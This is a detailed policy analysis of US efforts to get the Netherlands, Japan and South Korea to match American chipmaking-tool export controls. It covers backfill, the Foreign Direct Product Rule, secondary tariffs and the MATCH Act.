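# US pressure on allies to match its chip export controls

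## The proposal and the gap it is meant to close

In July 2025 the White House announced in *America's AI Action Plan* that it wanted US allies to adopt American export controls on advanced technology, including chips and the machines that make them. Under the heading "Align Protection Measures Globally", it wrote that allies should "follow U.S. controls, and not backfill", meaning that their companies should not sell what American companies are barred from selling. If allies do backfill, the United States should use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, by which it claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American technology, and secondary tariffs, which are import duties on a country's goods in response to its dealings with another country.

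The four bullet points are instructions to federal agencies. The Commerce and State Departments are to develop "complementary" technology protection measures, including in basic research and universities, and share information about them. The State Department is to lead a diplomatic plan to induce "key allies" to adopt matching controls across the whole supply chain, so that they do not supply adversaries with technologies that the United States is still seeking to control. Agencies are to build up controls among smaller groups of countries instead of relying on multilateral treaty bodies alone. These arrangements should cover all existing and future US controls, so an ally that agreed to them would be accepting some rules that Washington has not yet written. The Commerce and Defense Departments are to ensure that allies adopt US controls, help develop new ones, and prevent adversaries from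 supplying their defence industries or buying controlling stakes in defence suppliers.

A separate passage directs the Commerce Department to control exports of the sub-systems inside chipmaking machines. The White House's stated reason is that the United States and its allies control exports of the major machines but leave many of their components uncontrolled.

The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), described the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals, and neither of the two instruments appears in the four instructions to agencies. No ally is named either, but another law firm, Crowell & Moring (2025), said "key allies" probably meant Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The make-up of the chip industry also suggests these three.

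### Export controls and chipmaking

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software, technology or services go to certain countries or buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most US export controls. American chip rules include countrywide controls, which cover an item for every buyer in a country, and entity-based controls, which cover only named companies or plants. They also restrict what American citizens and residents may do, so an American engineer may need a licence to work on a foreign machine in an advanced Chinese plant.

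Most other governments base their export controls mainly on lists of goods. They take much of those lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that decides by consensus which civilian goods with military uses to control. Russia is a member and can block additions, which helps explain why the White House does not want to depend on such bodies.

A chip starts as a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. One machine deposits a thin film on it, another coats the film with a light-sensitive layer, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto that layer. An etching tool then cuts the pattern into the film, usually with a plasma. The plant cleans and inspects the wafer, then repeats the cycle dozens of times before the chip is complete. A plant that lacks any one of these machines cannot finish a wafer.

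Lithography largely determines how small a chip's features can be. The finest patterns come from extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which it has never been allowed to ship to China. The most advanced lithography machines China can still import are deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which print through a film of water. A plant with only DUV machines can still make advanced-node chips, which include AI processors, by printing and etching the same layer several times. This requires more etching and deposition per wafer, so the tools for those steps matter more to a Chinese plant than to a Taiwanese one with EUV.

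### What backfill is

Backfilling means selling a restricted buyer something that another country's firms are barred from selling it. Suppose a Chinese plant making advanced processors orders an etching tool from Lam Research, an American company. BIS refuses the licence because the buyer is an advanced-node plant. The plant then asks Tokyo Electron, Lam's Japanese rival, for a machine that does the same job. Japanese officials first check whether the machine's specifications put it on Japan's control list. If they do not, Tokyo Electron can normally ship it without a licence, install it and station engineers at the plant to maintain it. Lam loses the sale and years of service income, while the plant still gets an etching tool.

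Nobody in this example has broken a law, which separates backfill from smuggling. A smuggler uses false papers or a third country to get a controlled item to a forbidden buyer, and the remedy is better enforcement of existing rules. Enforcement does nothing against backfill, because the seller's own government permits the sale. China's third way around a refusal is to build the tool itself. Matched controls on finished machines cannot prevent that, though controls on sub-systems might slow it where Chinese toolmakers still buy components abroad.

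The example also illustrates two complaints that are often made together. The first is that the control failed to keep the tool from China, which is a security concern. The second is that the control is unfair to American firms. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives this complaint real weight, describing American toolmakers as watching from the sidelines while allied firms earn money in China. Washington could settle the fairness complaint by relaxing its own rules, so only the security complaint requires allies to tighten theirs.

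### Who could backfill

The Netherlands matters because ASML is based there. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists Canon and Nikon, both Japanese, as its main competitors in DUV machines. Of the two, only Nikon makes immersion machines. A Dutch ban without a Japanese one would therefore leave Nikon in the market, though it is a much smaller seller than ASML.

Published figures for ASML's dependence on China differ because they measure different things. Customers in China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's total net sales in 2025, down from 36.1% in 2024. The market research firm TrendForce gives 33% for 2025, but that is China's share of machine sales, which exclude servicing and upgrades. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts China at 27% of 2025 revenue. This doesn't match the company's accounts but is the same share that TrendForce (2025) reported for the second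 quarter alone, so CSIS probably mistook a quarterly figure for an annual one.

The two annual percentages together give a rough value for ASML's servicing in China. ASML's *Financial performance* reports total sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, including €24.5 billion from machines. China accounted for 29.1% of total sales, about €9.5 billion, and 33% of machine sales, about €8.1 billion. Chinese customers therefore paid roughly €1.4 billion for service and upgrades, about 4% of the company's sales. ChinaTalk says allied companies earn as much as 25% of their income from servicing tools in China. That figure is far too high for ASML, because service and upgrades bring in only a quarter of its sales worldwide.

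ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave that figure in January and repeated it in July. *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that he added in July that the same percentage of a higher company-wide forecast meant more money from China. The estimate was still about 20% in October, according to Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML forecast total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion at the start of the year, and a fifth of that would be about €7 billion to €8 billion. ASML's business in China is shrinking, then, but much of the fall in its percentage of sales comes from the AI boom, which has raised sales elsewhere.

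These figures show what the Netherlands has at stake if controls spread from advanced plants to all of China. They do not measure backfill, because many of the machines go to plants making older kinds of chip, which the American rules largely do not cover.

Japan has more companies that the controls could affect. Tokyo Electron makes etching and deposition tools and dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with the light-sensitive layer. It took about two-fifths of its sales from China in the financial year to March 2025, a larger share than ASML's. Nikon and Canon make lithography machines, Screen makes cleaning tools, and Kokusai Electric makes deposition equipment. Japan also supplies replacement parts. The lasers in DUV machines wear out, and ChinaTalk names Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton as the usual suppliers.

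South Korea matters mainly for its memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix, with the American company Micron, make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. If Micron may not sell HBM to a Chinese buyer, the two Korean companies are the obvious alternative suppliers, which makes South Korea a possible target of US pressure. Both companies also run large memory plants in China, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi and Dalian, and already depend on American permission to keep supplying them with foreign tools. Until the end of 2025 they held a standing American authorisation to ship US tools to those plants. Washington then moved them to yearly approvals, and CSIS mentions one-year waivers under which both companies import foreign DUV machines.

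### How the gap arose

On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed licence requirements on the sale of advanced AI chips to China and of tools for Chinese plants making advanced logic or memory chips. The rules also restricted Americans' support for such plants. The United States acted alone, and American toolmakers had to stop work at the affected plants almost at once. Their Dutch and Japanese rivals could keep working there, but without their American staff or any products that fell under US jurisdiction.

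In January 2023, US, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington that the Netherlands and Japan would introduce their own controls. They published no text, so outsiders cannot check what each side promised. This matters because, according to ChinaTalk, many in Congress now believe the allies have not kept their commitments.

In July 2023, Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list, including tools for etching, deposition, lithography, cleaning and inspection. The list does not mention China. Exporters need individual licences for most destinations outside a group of some forty friendly countries and territories, and officials decide each case. In September 2023, the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more capable immersion machines and some deposition tools.

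Two older immersion models, the 1970i and the 1980i, stayed off the Dutch list, although plants can use them to make advanced chips by printing layers repeatedly. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over sales of both models to advanced Chinese plants because the machines had American content. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licenses for both, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington. This is about the closest precedent for what the White House proposed a year later, because the United States first restricted a Dutch company's sales and a Dutch rule then replaced the American one. The Netherlands added some measuring and inspection tools to its controls in April 2025.

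In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments each imposed controls on items outside the Wassenaar lists. That is hard to reconcile, as a statement of law, with CSIS's argument that they cannot do so on their own. CSIS is more convincing on the weaker point that every addition requires a slow domestic procedure and exposes a national champion to Chinese retaliation. The European Union cannot easily impose the controls for the Dutch, because member states keep authority over their own export controls.

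BIS widened its controls on chipmaking tools in October 2023 and again in December 2024. Each round created new gaps between US controls and those of allies that had only just matched the previous round. In 2026, ChinaTalk found no substantive US update since the December 2024 round.

### The controls compared

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Countrywide licence rule for listed advanced tools; a much wider range needs a licence if bound for an advanced-node plant | Licences for EUV, the main DUV immersion models, and some deposition and inspection tools | Licences for the 23 types of 2023 and later additions | Mainly the Wassenaar lists; no national tool list on the Dutch or Japanese scale |
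| Parts | Licences for parts bound for advanced plants and for many parts bound for Chinese toolmakers; other sub-systems free | Many sub-systems free | Many sub-systems free | Many sub-systems free |
| Named buyers | The Entity List, which includes the chipmakers SMIC and YMTC | No public blacklist of Chinese chipmakers; officials judge each application | A list of foreign buyers that raise weapons concerns, not a chipmaking blacklist | No equivalent of the Entity List for chipmakers |
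| Servicing | Barred at advanced-node plants without a licence | Continues, with some limits | Continues | No bar like the American one |

The US and allied control lists overlap a good deal on finished machines, and Dutch rules impose most of the restrictions on the most advanced lithography machines. The rules differ more where the American ones depend on the buyer, because under a list based only on specifications, suppliers can sell an unlisted machine to any plant.

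Servicing is the widest gap, though accounts of it differ somewhat. ChinaTalk reports that the American companies KLA, Lam and Applied Materials may not maintain tools in advanced Chinese plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even in plants known to make advanced-node chips and on models they could no longer sell there. CSIS says the Dutch and Japanese governments have taken significant, often discreet steps to restrict the supplying and servicing of such plants, but does not list them. Both accounts may be right if the limits are partial. ASML warns investors that export controls may reduce its income from installed machines. An American rule already restricts the support its US staff can give to equipment bound for advanced plants in China, even if the equipment is not American, but the rule does not cover its other engineers.

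## How the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs work

The White House proposed two ways to pressure allies that leave these gaps open. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), BIS can require a foreign company to get an American licence to sell a machine that has never been in the United States. A secondary tariff pressures the company's government instead, by making the country's other exports more expensive for American buyers until the sales stop.

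### What the FDPR covers

The FDPR is a family of rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contained twelve of them as of August 2026, each for particular goods, destinations or buyers. The two for chipmaking tools come from BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which took effect that December. BIS explained that Chinese buyers were still getting foreign-made tools that were produced with US technology or contained chips that depended on it.

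The countrywide version covers the most advanced tools when the seller knows, or has reason to know, that they are going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The buyer-based version covers a much longer list of tools. At first it applied only to transactions with companies that BIS had marked with a "footnote 5" on the Entity List. The law firm Covington counted 16 of them, including affiliates of the chipmaker SMIC. By August 2026 BIS had extended this version to any plant in China that makes advanced logic chips or advanced DRAM, the working memory in computers. ChinaTalk's remark that there had been no substantive change since December 2024 was therefore either mistaken or is now out of date.

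A listed tool comes under US jurisdiction if it meets any of three conditions. The first is that it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, as when a company builds it from American designs. The second is that it comes from a foreign plant where an essential piece of equipment, such as a testing machine, is a direct product of US technology. The third is that it contains a part from such a plant. Covington describes this third condition as a new approach in these rules.

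That condition reaches furthest, because every modern chipmaking tool has chips in it. BIS found from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in chip plants that it presumes any chip came from a plant using at least one. It counts assembly, testing and packaging as production, so an American testing machine at the end of the process is enough. To rebut this presumption, a seller would have to trace each chip in its machine to the plants that made it and the tools in those plants. Few companies could do this, and most of those that tried would probably find an American tool.

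### A Dutch scanner under the rule

Suppose ASML wants to ship an NXT:2000i, one of its DUV immersion machines, from the Netherlands to a plant in China. The first step is to check whether the machine is on the countrywide list. BIS calculates the smallest feature a machine can print as 0.25 times the wavelength of its light, divided by the numerical aperture of its lens, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The NXT:2000i has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36 nanometres, within the list's limit of 45. A "dry" machine with the same light and an aperture of 0.93 would come out at about 52, so the list would not cover it.

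BIS also sets a limit on overlay, which is how closely the machine can align a new pattern with the one beneath it. Machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less are on the countrywide list, including the 2000i, which has an overlay of about 1.4. The buyer-based list covers the next band, up to 2.40 nanometres, which includes the older 1980i at about 1.6.

ASML's 2000i scanner is linked to US technology through the chips it contains. BIS presumes that a plant with American tools made those chips, and the scanner is going to China, so it is subject to US export rules. This makes it unnecessary to settle whether the scanner itself is a direct product of American technology, which lawyers could dispute at length because ASML designs its scanners mainly in the Netherlands.

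ASML still needs no American licence, because a tool can fall under US jurisdiction without requiring one. BIS exempts tools shipped from any of 33 listed countries, unless the company shipping them has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The Netherlands is on the list, so ASML needs only a Dutch licence. However, an ASML subsidiary would need American permission to transfer a 1980i between users inside China if the buyer-based version of the rule covered the transaction.

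### The de minimis rule

The de minimis rule is an older basis for US jurisdiction that depends on how much of a foreign product is American. The threshold is usually 25% of the product's value for shipments to China, and 10% for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* count only controlled content, meaning American items that would themselves need a licence or a licence exception for the final destination. If an immersion scanner bound for China costs €75 million, ASML could put up to €18.75 million of controlled American parts in it and stay outside the rule.

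A manufacturer can avoid this rule by buying fewer American parts, but that is unlikely to avoid the FDPR, which may cover a Dutch or Taiwanese chip if the plant that made it had American equipment.

BIS can also set the threshold at zero, as it did in 2023 to cover the 1970i and 1980i. It exempted any country that put the machines on its own control list, as Japan already had and the Netherlands later did. The December 2024 rule added zero thresholds for listed tools that contain an American-made chip, so such a chip is now enough to bring a listed tool under US jurisdiction under either approach.

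### From Huawei to a list of exempt countries

BIS's use of the FDPR against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, showed how much a foreign chipmaker would give up to comply. In May 2020 BIS required licences for chips that foreign plants made to Huawei's designs with American tools. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so in August BIS extended the rule to almost anything made with specified US technology if Huawei was a party to the sale.

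Taiwan had not forbidden these sales, but its largest chipmaker, TSMC, stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May and made its last shipments in September. Huawei had provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but TSMC could not run its plants without American tools, parts and maintenance. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business.

In December 2024 BIS combined this reach with exemptions, which make the rule useful in bargaining. Shipments from the 33 listed countries need no US licence under the countrywide version. Shipments from any other country are also exempt if it has what BIS considers equivalent controls, which means it must list the tool for control and review licence applications under the same policy as the United States. This is harder to satisfy than the 2023 condition, under which listing the tool was enough.

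The Netherlands and Japan are on the list, but South Korea is not. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), still lacked South Korea when the site checked it in December 2025. A Korean company therefore needs an American licence to ship China a tool on the countrywide list, unless South Korea has equivalent controls. Under the buyer-based version, South Korea gets better terms than Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan, because a licence is needed for only one category of tools, and only if South Korea doesn't control those tools itself.

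South Korea has no such protection for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the same rule, BIS put HBM under a different version of the FDPR that exempts no country. Samsung and SK Hynix need a US licence to sell HBM to China, and BIS normally refuses if the buyer is Chinese. An exception covers less capable memory that goes straight to a packaging plant under strict conditions. Apart from that, US law already stops the Korean companies from replacing Micron.

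The Netherlands benefits from being on the list of 33 because its controls might not count as equivalent. The Dutch regulations, translated in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, require licences based on a tool's technology or performance. Dutch officials then judge each application, whereas BIS starts from a presumption of denial for Chinese buyers of advanced tools. BIS said it listed these governments because they belong to multilateral export control bodies and have the authority to control key tools, but it did not require them to use that authority.

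BIS could credibly threaten the Netherlands under its existing regulations. If it removed the country from the exemption list, ASML's scanners, which are already under US jurisdiction, would need US licences. It could also target a single company by notifying it that its foreign-made goods are subject to US rules and need a licence.

The exemptions gave American companies a grievance because the United States is not on its own list of exempt countries. Under the buyer-based version, an American toolmaker's factory in Malaysia needs a licence for a long list of tools, while a Japanese company's factory next door needs one for a much shorter list. BIS partly allowed for this by reviewing applications case by case when an exempt foreign machine does the same job, unless the buyer's entry on the Entity List sets a different policy. In doing so, it came close to admitting that refusing a licence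 achieves little if a rival can make the sale.

### What happens to a company that disobeys

A company that ships without a required licence faces a civil fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. For a €75 million scanner, the fine could be €150 million. Deliberate violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years. In 2023 BIS fined the American disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for supplying Huawei with more than seven million foreign-made drives. This was backfill by an American company, since Seagate took the business after its two competitors stopped selling to Huawei when the rule changed.

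BIS can also issue a denial order, which forbids everyone to supply a company with goods subject to US export rules. It issued one in April 2018 against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips and announced within a month that its main operations had stopped. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its leadership. BIS lifted the order in July.

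ASML is vulnerable in the same way, since it makes its scanners' light sources in San Diego and other modules in Connecticut. But the United States depends on ASML too. Intel, Micron and TSMC's plants in Arizona need its machines, and Nvidia's most advanced processors are made with them. A denial order that stopped ASML's production would damage American chipmaking within months, so I expect the United States would fine ASML or refuse it a licence long before issuing one.

 

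### Secondary tariffs and their record

The United States imposes a secondary tariff on a country to punish it for trading with a third country, whereas an ordinary tariff responds to the country's own trade with the United States, such as its exports of subsidised steel. A secondary sanction cuts a particular foreign bank or company off from American finance or customers, but a secondary tariff falls on exporters throughout the country, most of whom had nothing to do with the offending trade.

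President Trump introduced the idea of secondary tariffs in March 2025 with an order allowing 25% duties on all goods from any country that imported Venezuelan oil. The administration never imposed the duties. The threat initially led the Indian refiner Reliance to stop buying and some Chinese traders to hold back, but Venezuela's exports had recovered by the autumn.

India was the first country to pay a secondary tariff. In August 2025 Trump added 25% to the duties on most Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, bringing the total to 50%. He removed the extra duty in February 2026, saying India had agreed to stop. Indian purchases had fallen by then, but the fall can't be attributed to the tariff alone, because in October the United States had also put sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. China bought more Russian crude than India and faced no such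 tariff. The case suggests that a large country can hold out for months against a very high duty, even when it could buy the same product elsewhere.

### What the Supreme Court left

Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president "regulate" imports in a national emergency. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law does not let the president impose tariffs, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. The government had to refund importers, as Wiseman (2026) describes in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*. The ruling did not affect sanctions under the same law, so the president may still use it to block a foreign company's transactions.

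Four older laws remain, and none of them mentions a country's exports to third countries.

| Law | Condition | Limits | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | A serious balance-of-payments problem | 15% for 150 days, normally on all countries alike | Trump's 10% global duty expired on 24 July |
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | Imports of a product threaten national security | No maximum rate; applies product by product | In use for steel, cars and other goods |
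| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | A foreign practice is unfair and burdens US commerce | No maximum rate; requires an investigation | The basis of the duties that replaced Section 122 |
| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | A country discriminates against US commerce | 50% | No president had used it before the ruling |

Section 122 tariffs are too short-lived and too general to punish one ally. Section 338 allows a high rate against a single country that discriminates against American goods, but the Netherlands does not do that by letting ASML sell to China. The president could tax imported chipmaking tools under Section 232, and the Commerce Department opened an investigation of chips and tools in 2025. But the buyers of those tools would be the plants that Washington wants companies to build in the United States.

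Section 301 has been the administration's main tariff law since July. *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws* (Datoc, 2026) reports the largest use of it so far, and Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire* gives the rates as 10% and 12.5% on most imports. The administration has also used it against single countries. In July it announced 25% duties on some Brazilian goods, a year after opening the case. Newsroom America's *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027* (2026) describes an intellectual property case against Vietnam that began in May 2026, with a decision due by 28 February 2027.

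A case against the Netherlands would probably rest on the fairness complaint, since Section 301 covers harm to American commerce, not Chinese chips. The US Trade Representative could argue that it is unreasonable for a government to let its companies take sales that American companies must refuse. The obvious reply is that Lam and Applied Materials lost those sales because of an American rule. Courts usually defer to the president in such cases, so the argument might survive, but the case would take months to prepare and importers would certainly sue.

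### A 25% duty on Dutch goods

The United States imported about $34 billion of Dutch goods in 2024, so an extra 25% duty would come to about $8.5 billion a year if trade did not change. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that strict controls could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales in China at risk. The two sums are nearly equal, but the first is a tax on Dutch goods and the second is one company's revenue.

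American importers would pay the $8.5 billion to US customs. After the American tariffs of 2018, foreign suppliers hardly cut their prices, so American buyers bore most of the cost at first. Dutch exporters would pay $1.7 billion if they absorbed a fifth of the new duty, or lose about $5 billion in sales if they kept their prices and lost 15% of their American trade. These exporters sell medicines, machinery, fuel and beer. They include ASML, whose American customers would pay more for scanners unless Washington exempted them.

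ASML and its suppliers would bear the cost of giving in. At ASML's gross margin of about 53%, the $9 billion in revenue represents about $4.8 billion in profit before research and other overheads. The $9 billion is also an upper limit, since JPMorgan expects the proposed US law to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, an article on a Taiwanese news site, though China provides about 20% of its sales. On these figures, a Dutch government that cared only about money would have no clear reason to give in, and Washington would need a higher duty or another threat.

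The Netherlands could not retaliate against the duty or make a separate tariff deal by itself, because the European Union sets tariffs and negotiates trade agreements for all its members. American customs officers can still single out Dutch goods, as they did with goods from particular member states in 2019 during the dispute over Airbus subsidies. But a 25% duty would exceed the 15% ceiling that the EU and the United States agreed for most goods in 2025. It would also be a clear case for using the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows joint retaliation when a foreign government uses trade to force a policy on a member state.

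Something close to this happened in January 2026, when Trump threatened duties on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. EU governments discussed retaliating together, and he withdrew the threat within days, after talks with the head of NATO. The EU's response may not have changed his mind, but the episode shows how quickly a penalty on one member becomes a dispute with all of them. Export controls remain national, so the United States can ask the Dutch government alone for a new one, but threatening tariffs to get it brings the rest of the EU into the dispute.

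### Export-control promises in trade agreements

The US has already used tariffs to obtain promises on export controls, though these were general tariffs, not secondary ones. In October 2025 Malaysia signed an agreement that limited the US tariff on most of its goods to 19%. In return it agreed, among many other things, to align with US export controls and to keep its companies from backfilling sales that the controls block. Cambodia signed similar terms the same day. Malaysia tests and packages a large share of the world's chips, but it has no company comparable to ASML or Tokyo Electron, so it gave up less by making this promise than the Netherlands or Japan would. The agreement was not yet in force when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs it was meant to reduce.

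Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, while negotiating with the United States over tariffs, and the two sides' February 2026 trade agreement includes Taiwanese commitments on export controls. The timing is consistent with US tariff pressure, but Taiwan also has strong reasons of its own to keep chip technology from China.

The EU promised less in its joint statement with the United States in August 2025. In a passage about American AI chips that Europe wanted to buy, the EU said it planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to prevent technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The statement also mentioned cooperation on export controls in general terms, but the European Commission had no power to promise an end to ASML's sales to China.

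## The MATCH Act and the responses of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

By 5 December 2026, the Trump administration had not used the Foreign Direct Product Rule or secondary tariffs to stop an ally's toolmaker from selling to China. The rule still exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan in August, and the only country to pay a secondary tariff, India, paid it over Russian oil. Members of Congress from both parties want to take this decision away from the administration. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, on 2 April. It would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking tools. If an ally missed the deadline, US officials would have to control its companies' sales directly.

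### How the bill would work

The process starts with two lists, one of tools and one of Chinese plants. A tool is listed if China and other "countries of concern" cannot make it both in sufficient volume and as well as the market leader. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets the volume threshold at 75% of those countries' demand. A Chinese tool passes the quality test if a chipmaker elsewhere would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's.

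Some tools go on the list automatically. The Senate bill names all DUV immersion machines. The House committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), covers them by using an existing BIS category without its overlay limits. Under either version, ASML could no longer expect to sell an older 1980i scanner to a Chinese plant making chips for cars, a sale that now normally needs only a Dutch licence.

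The list includes plants that make advanced-node chips, certain sites of SMIC and of the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and every Chinese toolmaker. For these buyers, the controls cover listed tools and any other item, including components, that the United States can bring under its jurisdiction.

American officials must meanwhile ask allies to adopt equivalent controls. Under the House versions, the Commerce Department must extend US controls to any supplier country that has not adopted such controls by the deadline. It could remove the country's exemption from the Foreign Direct Product Rule or restrict the American parts in its machines. An ally that later adopts matching controls can get the American ones lifted. If it then weakens its controls, even by granting licences more generously, US officials must reimpose theirs within 60 days. The Netherlands would therefore have to give up much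 of its discretion over individual licences and lengthen its control list.

The bill covers any friendly country that makes a listed tool or component, without naming specific allies. The committee gives optics and lasers as possible examples. The bill could therefore cover Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's scanners.

The Senate bill gives the administration more discretion. Before extending controls to an ally, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch could decline to certify this, and the bill does not specify what would happen then.

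### The four versions

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, April | Defense bill text, December, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and plant lists due | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days | Not reported |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Not reported |
| Servicing at listed plants | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required | Licence required |
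| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years | Not reported |

Negotiators were expected to publish the December text within days. *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*, an article in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, reports that the text puts talks with allies first and requires US permission for servicing instead of banning it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives the deadline as 150 days, as does *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), published a week earlier by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

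The House committee had already made the concession on servicing in April. How much it helps ASML depends on how BIS handles the licence applications, because a licensing requirement is effectively a ban if BIS refuses almost every application.

The change to the deadline is more important. If the president signed the bill on 20 December, allies would have until 19 May 2027 under the 150-day version and until 17 August under the 240-day one. After the understanding of January 2023, Japan took about six months to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands took about seven. Both would have met a 240-day deadline but missed a 150-day one, even though they had already agreed to act.

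### Into the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. Its supporters then sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July, it and two bills on AI chips were due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three bills.

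The politics changed in November, after a spying scandal involving the chip designer Nvidia. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes the House speaker, Mike Johnson, on a growing consensus for limits on chip exports. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills. According to الاقتصادية, this was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Both chambers still had to pass the final package and the president had to sign it. The White House often asks for changes at this stage.

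### The Netherlands

The Dutch government has objected most loudly. In mid-November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". His main argument is that the Dutch government should decide what threatens Dutch security and which machines may be exported from the Netherlands. He also argues that the bill would put European industry at a disadvantage (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

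The Dutch government accepts some controls on ASML. In 2024 it replaced the American restriction on two older immersion models with its own. The MATCH Act would also let Dutch controls replace American ones, but only if Dutch officials adopted a presumption of denial and applied it to ordinary Chinese plants as well as advanced ones.

Sjoerdsma said his priority was to get the bill out of the defense package, because its inclusion made it much more likely to pass. Dutch members of parliament opposed the bill in a letter, and ten of them submitted a motion on 27 November calling for the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial parts. Prime Minister Rob Jetten appealed to Congress, and EU trade ministers backed the Dutch on 30 November. Scott approved the package three days later. This campaign may have contributed to the softer servicing rule, but the Dutch did not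 get what they asked for.

ASML has called the bill a bad idea that would speed up the development of Chinese tools, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026).

### Japan

The Japanese government and Tokyo Electron have been much quieter, although Tokyo Electron depends more on China than ASML does. Japan has reasons both to accept tighter controls and to fear them. It relies on the United States for defence. Its relations with China worsened sharply in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. In January 2026 China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces.

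That ban shows how China could punish Japan for new controls. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals it needs for cars. Japan would also face any American tariff alone, without the EU support that the Netherlands has. The Japanese government therefore has good reason to negotiate privately, so its silence is weak evidence that it would accept the bill.

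### South Korea

South Korea is mainly concerned about the American permission that Samsung and SK Hynix need for their plants in China. In October 2022 BIS exempted these plants from its new tool controls for one year, and in 2023 it extended the exemption indefinitely.

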